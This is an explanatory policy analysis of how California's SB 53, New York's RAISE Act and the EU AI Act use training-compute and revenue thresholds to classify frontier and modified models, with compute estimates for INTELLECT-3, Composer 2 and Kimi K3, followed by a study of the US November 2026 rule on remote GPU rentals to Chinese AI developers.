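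### Who counts as a frontier developer in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, and the bill text from the New York State Senate also lists RL by name. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $170 million.

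Neither definition mentions rollouts. They probably count, since generating them is part of RL compute, but a developer near the threshold could argue that only the learner trains the model. The difference could be large, because rollouts made up 64 percent of the GPU-hours in Ai2's RL.

Both laws also leave unclear whose compute counts. They define a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to pass the threshold. Suppose one company publishes a base trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL. The resulting model, at 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is a frontier model, but on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer. A court could instead add the base's compute to the second company's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes compute from all stages. The New York law does not cover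 companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Both laws also have a revenue test. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines an affiliate as any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner.

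California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework covering several topics, including how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risk from internal use (Mayer Brown, 2025). Putting weights online counts as a release because the definition of "deploy" quoted by Counsel Stack includes making a model available for copying or modification.

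The revenue test adds duties only for companies that have already met the compute test. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no duties under either law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law was meant for small developers.

The original 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, and exempted accredited universities doing academic research. It also covered smaller models distilled from a larger one if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The legislature later replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

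The distillation clause would not have covered any of the cheap reproductions of reasoning models, although it sounds as if it would, because they cost too little. Sky-T1 cost $450, and the GPUs for INTELLECT-3, which learned from DeepSeek's outputs before its RL training, cost at most about $2.2 million.

### The European rules for modifiers

The EU's AI Act, which has no revenue test, singles out a smaller group of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is exempt even above that level. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

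Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but Forkast reports that the duties for general-purpose models did not change.

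A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The Commission calls this an indicative criterion. The broader test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In most cases, a modifier that becomes a new provider only has to document its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

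What counts as training compute depends on the model. For an ordinary model, only compute that "directly" contributes to updating the parameters counts, which probably leaves out rollouts. For systemic risk, the total is cumulative and includes the compute behind any weights the developer started from, as well as the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer threw away. The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name, but a rollout is text a model generates for its own training, so it almost certainly counts toward this total. Failed experiments, evaluations and the training of a distillation teacher don't count.

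| | SB 53 and RAISE | EU, general-purpose | EU, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
| Approximate cost | $170 million | $170,000 | $17 million |
| Does later RL count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do rollouts count? | Probably | Probably not | Almost certainly |
| Revenue test | $500 million, for extra duties | None | None |

These definitions produce odd results. The compute used for RL rollouts would count if the base were Kimi K3, at an estimated 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it were Kimi K2.5, an ordinary model at about 5.8 × 10²⁴. A developer could also add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a base of 9 × 10²⁴, bringing the total above 10²⁵, and would not normally become a provider, because the modification would be only 22 percent of the original.

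The site constraint makes no difference under any of these laws, because they count operations wherever the GPUs are. If scattered contributors train a model together, the Commission expects the group's coordinator to be the provider in most cases. For INTELLECT-2, that would have been Prime Intellect, not the owners of the gaming cards.

### INTELLECT-3: up to half of its base, or a few percent

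Prime Intellect had 512 H200s for two months, or 737,280 GPU-hours. An H200 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Senghaas and colleagues don't give the share of that peak they achieved across the whole period, so the 30 percent here is an assumption:

737,280 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP

For the base model, the Commission suggests multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. In a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the active ones are the sensible choice. Z.ai reported training GLM-4.5, the larger sibling of INTELLECT-3's base, on 23 trillion tokens. If the smaller model saw as many,

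6 × 12 billion × 23 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One third of the base model's training compute is 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The two months of computing come to 48 percent of the base model's training compute, which is above the one-third threshold. At 21 percent utilisation instead of 30, they would come to about a third.

But this calculation includes rollouts, trial runs and idle time, most of which don't count for an ordinary model. Counting only the tokens used to update the model gives a much smaller figure. The main fine-tuning stage used about 217 billion tokens, or 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1 percent of the base model's training compute. An RL step used at most 4,096 rollouts of 65,536 tokens each, or 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even if RL had run for the whole two months with every rollout at its maximum length, the updates would have added about 4 percent.

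The formula leaves out the extra arithmetic a model needs to handle long texts, which could multiply these figures several times. The total would probably still be under the one-third threshold, so Prime Intellect probably isn't a provider under the guidelines. If it were, its duties would cover only its own changes. A free and open-source licence would also exempt it from the documentation requirement, so it would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the data it added.

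The result could have been different if Z.ai had published less. When a modifier can't find or estimate the compute used to train an ordinary base model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a seventeenth of the limit above, and Prime Intellect might well have exceeded it. A small company can therefore become a regulated provider because its supplier disclosed too little about the base model.

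This uncertainty doesn't affect whether the model reaches the higher thresholds. Adding all 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP to the base gives 2.4 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the European threshold for systemic risk and a fortieth of the American threshold.

### Composer 2 and 2.5: above one threshold, below the other

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't give Cursor's total compute, so an estimate has to start from the base. For Kimi K2.5's 32 billion active parameters, Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies about 30 trillion training tokens. If Cursor did 75 percent of the computing behind Composer 2 and 85 percent of that behind Composer 2.5, as some accounts say, then

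total = compute of Kimi K2.5 ÷ (1 − Cursor's share)

Composer 2: 5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Composer 2.5: 5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.15 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The totals are sensitive to the shares. The total for Composer 2.5 drops to 2.9 × 10²⁵ if Cursor's share was 80 percent and rises to 5.8 × 10²⁵ if it was 90 percent. It is also unclear whether the shares include rollouts.

The amounts are at least plausible for a company with tens of thousands of GPUs. Running at 30 percent of peak throughput, 20,000 H100s could do Cursor's part of the work in about 34 days for Composer 2 and 64 days for Composer 2.5.

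The legal conclusions are more reliable than the totals. Cursor meets the one-third test if it did more than 25 percent of the combined computing, and the total exceeds 10²⁵ if Cursor did more than 42 percent. Even if Kimi K2.5 had been trained on only half as many tokens, the reported shares would put Composer 2 at about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The total would reach the American threshold only if Cursor did more than 94 percent.

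Cursor could contest the European classification by arguing that a coding specialist isn't a general-purpose model. That argument seems weak because Composer 2 also plans, searches the web and answers questions, and it started from a general-purpose model. Cursor could also try to show that Composer 2 is less capable than the most advanced models, but it would bear the burden of proof, and it describes Composer 2 in its own report as "a frontier-level coding model".

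| Model | Estimated total FLOP | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | Up to 2.4 × 10²⁴ | No duties | Probably none for Prime Intellect |
| Composer 2 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Cursor: probably systemic-risk duties |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Cursor: probably systemic-risk duties |
| Kimi K3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Moonshot: probably systemic-risk duties |

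These duties apply only to models a company offers on the EU market. SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, probably has duties in California because of Grok. Cursor said the model it was building with SpaceXAI would use ten times the total compute. If the comparison was with Composer 2.5, that would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What a third of the base's compute misses

The Commission reasonably expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, but smaller modifications can do so too. The RL run behind R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics used only 3.6 percent as many GPU-hours as training V3-Base. If another company had done that run on DeepSeek's base, it would have used about a ninth of the compute needed to become a provider, or less if rollouts didn't count toward the total.

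The broader test might still apply, since R1-Zero's capabilities clearly changed. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold more strictly, treating modifiers as providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than one third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

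These thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a model. Ord's figures suggest that anyone running an open-weight model can make up for less RL by having it think for longer. Ord has argued that a fast shift towards this use of compute would undermine governance by training thresholds.

A fixed threshold also becomes a worse measure of ability as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Some worrying abilities probably already take less compute than the American threshold. GLM-5.3, which turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, would have needed 23 times the compute of GLM-4.7 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

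Other critics complain that the European threshold catches too many models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. By the following spring, tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵, and the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

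Raising the threshold would leave out more models that are dangerous despite using little compute. At 10²⁶, the European rules would no longer presume systemic risk for Composer 2, Composer 2.5 or Kimi K3. No single threshold can exempt routine large models and also cover dangerous ones trained with less compute.

### Filters, company size and capability tests

Defenders of thresholds can accept much of this criticism. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but uses it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30 percent. Crossing the threshold is meant to start an assessment in which a provider can show that its model isn't among the most advanced.

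Compute still works fairly well as a first filter for general ability. INTELLECT-3, at up to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 17 points in science. Composer 2 used about ten times as much compute and matched the leaders only in coding. No developer described here has matched the leaders in general ability on a small total budget. But the filter is only useful if another check catches the models it misses, and a narrow skill such as hacking may need much less compute than general ability.

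The European rules have such a backstop, since the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California and New York have no equivalent in their definitions. However, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the state should update its definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

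Rules based on a developer's size avoid having to measure each model. A company that spends billions on research can afford safety staff and audits, and it is likely to build the next dangerous model even if its current one is harmless. Size is also harder to game than the compute of one run, because a company can't reduce its revenue by splitting training into stages.

But size-based rules exempt small developers by design. Prime Intellect's annualized revenue of just over $100 million is about a fifth of the American revenue threshold. A revenue test also misses a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. New York's abandoned test, based on $100 million in computing costs, would have suited such a company better.

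Capability evaluation addresses the risk most directly, and European law already relies on it in principle. The Act defines systemic risk by capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and high compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission treats this level as one that can change. As the frontier rises, a provider could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, even though it can do everything that caused concern a year earlier. A moving standard works poorly for open models, which tend to match past frontier models, so a test for dangerous skills needs a fixed one.

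Testing every modified model would also be expensive. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may be inconsistent at first. Anyone can download a base model and train a variant without telling an evaluator, so relying only on tests of finished models would miss many variants.

A more practical approach is to test the open base before release, including what it could do after cheap RL. R1-Zero's run cost about $202,000. A similar run on Kimi K3, which has almost three times as many active parameters, might cost $600,000, or about 2 percent of the estimated cost of K3's final training. An evaluator could spend that much on RL for hacking or biology and measure the result. If RL mostly elicits abilities the base already has, this test would show much of what a small developer could achieve. It would show less about long runs that add new abilities,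 but those use more compute and are more likely to cross a compute threshold.

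## Rented compute as a point of control: the US rule of November 2026

A developer that spreads an RL run over five countries may still rent from only two companies. A government can then act through those companies without finding the developer's machines or setting a training threshold. The United States has tried this with Chinese AI developers since November 19, 2026. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to use advanced chips on a large scale for these developers.

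Early signs suggest that the rule can reach large renters. The licence threshold equals about 758 H100s, far too few to pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in a reasonable time but enough for an RL run the size of R1's. The rule has little effect on small renters, people who own their GPUs, or anyone who trains weights already public.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The paper lists four properties of compute that help a regulator, and a multi-site RL run weakens three of them.

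| Property | How it helps a regulator | Effect of spreading an RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large clusters use thousands of chips and a lot of power | Much weaker, because each site is smaller |
| Excludability | A supplier can refuse access to a chip | Somewhat weaker, because several providers have to refuse |
| Quantifiability | Officials can measure and verify computing power | Somewhat weaker, because each provider sees only its own share |
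| Concentrated supply | A few firms dominate chip design and manufacture | None |

Dispersing a run makes it harder to detect, which matters most for very large runs. The rough estimate for OpenAI's flagship RL run is 46,000 GPUs generating rollouts for a year. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the GPUs would draw 64 megawatts at one site, but only 1.3 megawatts at each of 50 sites. An inspector looking for unusual power use would probably miss the smaller sites. But the developer would still pay about $800 million in rent, which would leave contracts and invoices with every provider.

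Exclusion also becomes harder, but only for the rollouts, because a run can continue after losing some of its rollout machines. A provider that cut off the learner would stop the run altogether.

Providers can count the GPU-hours they sell, but if a developer uses four providers, each counts only its own share. Rollouts are also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, since both involve a model generating text. A regulator that wanted to count only training would need to know much more about a customer's work than one that counted all computing.

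Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would stop a buyer from combining them into a very large cluster. Dispersal undermines this enforcement method in particular, because the limits would do little to restrict rollouts, though they would still constrain pretraining and the learner.

### Who rents out the GPUs

Developers can rent GPUs from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from smaller GPU clouds such as Lambda and Nebius, or through marketplaces such as vast.ai. They can also buy rollouts without renting a machine, from Fireworks AI or Baseten, which run models for customers.

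More companies sell AI compute than own the chips that provide it. Startups that run AI models for customers have been leasing capacity from cloud companies and reselling it without buying chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Some are now buying chips because they can't find enough capacity to lease. A developer that buys rollouts from a reseller depends on at least two companies, and either can refuse to supply it.

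Data on ownership are limited. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that self-built data centres made up 48 percent of live American capacity in June 2026, and that the largest cloud companies led the build-out. In Southeast Asia, by contrast, she writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market. These figures cover data centres in general, and rollout capacity is probably less concentrated because it can include small sites and gaming cards.

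The known dispersed runs involved few companies. A regulator with questions about Composer 2 could have asked Fireworks AI, Amazon or Cursor itself. INTELLECT-2 was more dispersed, but Prime Intellect coordinated all the contributors, so it knew more about the run than any cloud provider would.

### From selling chips to renting them

For years, American export law barred companies from selling certain chips to China but not from renting them to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

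The US government moved towards regulating rentals during 2026. In January, a rule in the Federal Register made some licences for chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its remote users. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that chips for a company headquartered in China can need a licence even if the company operates them abroad. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. By August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

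The November rule narrows the 2009 position without reversing it. It controls the use of the chip but doesn't treat the rental as an export. This gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) influence over foreign cloud companies that have no American customers or offices, because they still need chips based on American technology. BIS states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from using remote rentals to get around the limits on shipments.

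### What the rule requires

The rule covers anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a country, knowing that a data centre will use it to supply a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out what suppliers have to do:

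- Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.
- If a data centre begins supplying significant computing to such companies after it already has the chips, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence.
- Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

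BIS decides on license applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. The renter does not have to apply for a license itself unless it also handles the chips.

The threat to cut off future chips should matter to companies whose business is renting out the newest ones, but it matters much less to an owner that plans to use only the GPUs it already has.

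Due diligence can involve several layers of companies. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre of the Malaysian group YTL, according to a link to related coverage in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The building's owner might know little about the final customer. The rule addresses this by covering indirect as well as direct access.

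### A threshold of 758 H100s

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" computing as 12 million units of total processing performance. US export law calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers,

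989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 758 H100s

A few hundred of Nvidia's newer B300s would reach the same total. The table compares the threshold with hardware from the runs described earlier. DeepSeek is the only Chinese company in the table, so the other rows are included only for scale.

| Hardware | Processing performance | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1's extra RL, 224 H100s | 3.5 million | 30% |
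| R1-Zero, 512 H800s | 8.1 million | 68% |
| INTELLECT-3, 512 H200s | 8.1 million | 68% |
| Learner for full RL on Kimi K3, 560 H100s | 8.9 million | 74% |
| Olmo 3's cluster, 1,024 H100s | 16.2 million | 135% |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3, 2,048 H800s | 32.4 million | 270% |

Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It is certainly low for pretraining. Kimi K3's final training probably took about 16 million GPU-hours, or 2.4 years on 758 H100s. An RL run on K3 comparable to R1-Zero's would take perhaps 300,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 days on the same number of H100s. The rule therefore restricts the supply of new base models much more than it restricts small RL runs on existing ones.

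It also measures capacity regardless of the type of work. BIS says it wants to limit computing that could train or run advanced models. A provider therefore doesn't have to decide whether a customer's text generation counts as training, so the approach is well suited to rollouts. To apply the exemption for recommender systems, however, providers do have to know what the customer is doing.

The rule counts the capacity of several sites together if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. One company's sites could easily fit that description if they share a dispersed RL run. Operators with several sites can't assume that BIS will treat each one separately.

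The rule is less clear about whether a data centre must count all its covered customers together. One passage refers to computing for "an entity", and another to computing for "companies". If customers are counted together, 76 Chinese startups renting ten H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold, although none of them could train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

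### The expected delay at Moonshot

Unnamed people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. This is the worst case, and BIS may still grant some licences.

The forecast does suggest what the rule could mean for developers who build on Moonshot's models. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and each new Moonshot model comes out equally far behind it. The newest model then gets older until the next one replaces it, so on average

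extra lag = release interval ÷ 2

Going from six months to 12 would raise this lag from three months to six, so a small developer would on average start from a base three months further behind. Switching to Amazon's Ergo would limit the loss to about three months at most, if Amazon kept pace with the frontier.

If Chinese releases slow down next year, the chip rule and better safeguards against distillation may both be responsible, which will make the rule's effect hard to isolate. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the newspaper's sources said that increasingly effective safeguards had already delayed the model, and that the rule could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

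Better methods could offset some of the shortage. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Z.ai has an obvious interest in making that claim, but if the figures are right, a developer could make up for much of the missing computing through design, at least once. Sastry and colleagues list such algorithmic progress among the main limits of compute governance.

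### How suppliers have reacted

Nvidia had begun to restrict overseas rentals before the rule appeared. On November 9, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a quota of at least 51 percent non-Chinese use. If partners apply the quota to each site, Chinese customers could use at most 49 percent of a site's capacity. In that case, the federal threshold is the tighter limit for any site with more than about 1,550 H100s.

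Nvidia went further after the rule took effect and told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). BIS would find it difficult to supervise hundreds of rental companies directly, but the supply chain is concentrated. Most of these companies want chips from the same manufacturer, which can stop shipping to them.

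Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers are now approaching American ones, The Business Times reported in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The rent for a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. The rule may have contributed, but the market already had too many servers that month, so the price drop alone is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

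These reactions support the idea that governments can reach renters through providers, at least when the renters need a lot of computing. Moonshot's own search for capacity also supports it. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking Nvidia chips through European GPU clouds (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Few providers could supply what it wanted, and the trade press covered the search within days, which does not happen when a university looks for 16 GPUs.

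By December 5 the rule had been in force for 16 days, and the deadline for existing suppliers was more than two months away. It was too early to know how many data centres would apply for licences, how many licences BIS would grant, or how much Chinese training would stop.

The rule also selects companies by nationality, which is easier to check than how dangerous their work is. A safety regulator would want to know about any developer whose total computing passed some level, which might be spread over several providers. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud providers to report large training runs. For dispersed RL, the reports would have to include rollouts, and one office would have to combine the reports.

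### Costs and gaps

Customer checks burden small users most. Renting 16 H100s from two providers for four hours costs about $108. If each provider spent two hours checking the customer's ownership, at $50 an hour, the checks would cost $200, which is less than 0.1% of a $300,000 contract. A provider that has to check everyone may prefer to turn away small or foreign customers, and a developer that rents from many providers has to go through the checks with each one.

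Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls, partly to protect privacy. The 12 million threshold does this to some extent, since a provider with little Chinese business needs no licence for it. But the provider still has to know its customers well enough to be sure it is below the threshold. Large clouds can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more customers than a small GPU cloud, so the rule may leave small developers with fewer places to rent.

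The rule will also hurt some users with no connection to China. A separate part of it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. A Brazilian startup that wants its own small cluster must now wait for a licence, as must a local cloud company that would have rented to it. Small developers elsewhere may gain a little if Asian data centres cut prices to replace lost Chinese customers.

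The rule applies to covered American chips wherever they are, which narrows the gap left by non-American providers. Morrison Foerster notes that putting a covered chip inside a foreign-made server does not remove it from control, however small its share of the server's value. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on their own chip supply. But the rule depends on foreign companies still wanting American technology, and strict controls give them a reason to buy elsewhere, a risk that Sastry and colleagues call decoupling.

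Privately owned GPUs are harder to cover, because there may be no rental company to investigate the user. Gaming cards are useful for RL on small models, but the largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware. Private hardware is therefore a serious gap for small models and a minor one for the largest. Closing it would mean monitoring individuals' computers, and the harm to privacy would probably far outweigh the benefit.

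Controls on rentals cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The new rule has no provision for this, and it even removes the export category that the Biden administration created in January 2025 for certain model weights. A provider could still refuse to rent GPUs to someone who wants to train a published model for harmful purposes, but it would have to learn of those purposes first, and training a narrow skill may take only a few days of RL. An American university that trains Kimi K3 today can continue, and will be affected only if the rule delays Moonshot's next model.
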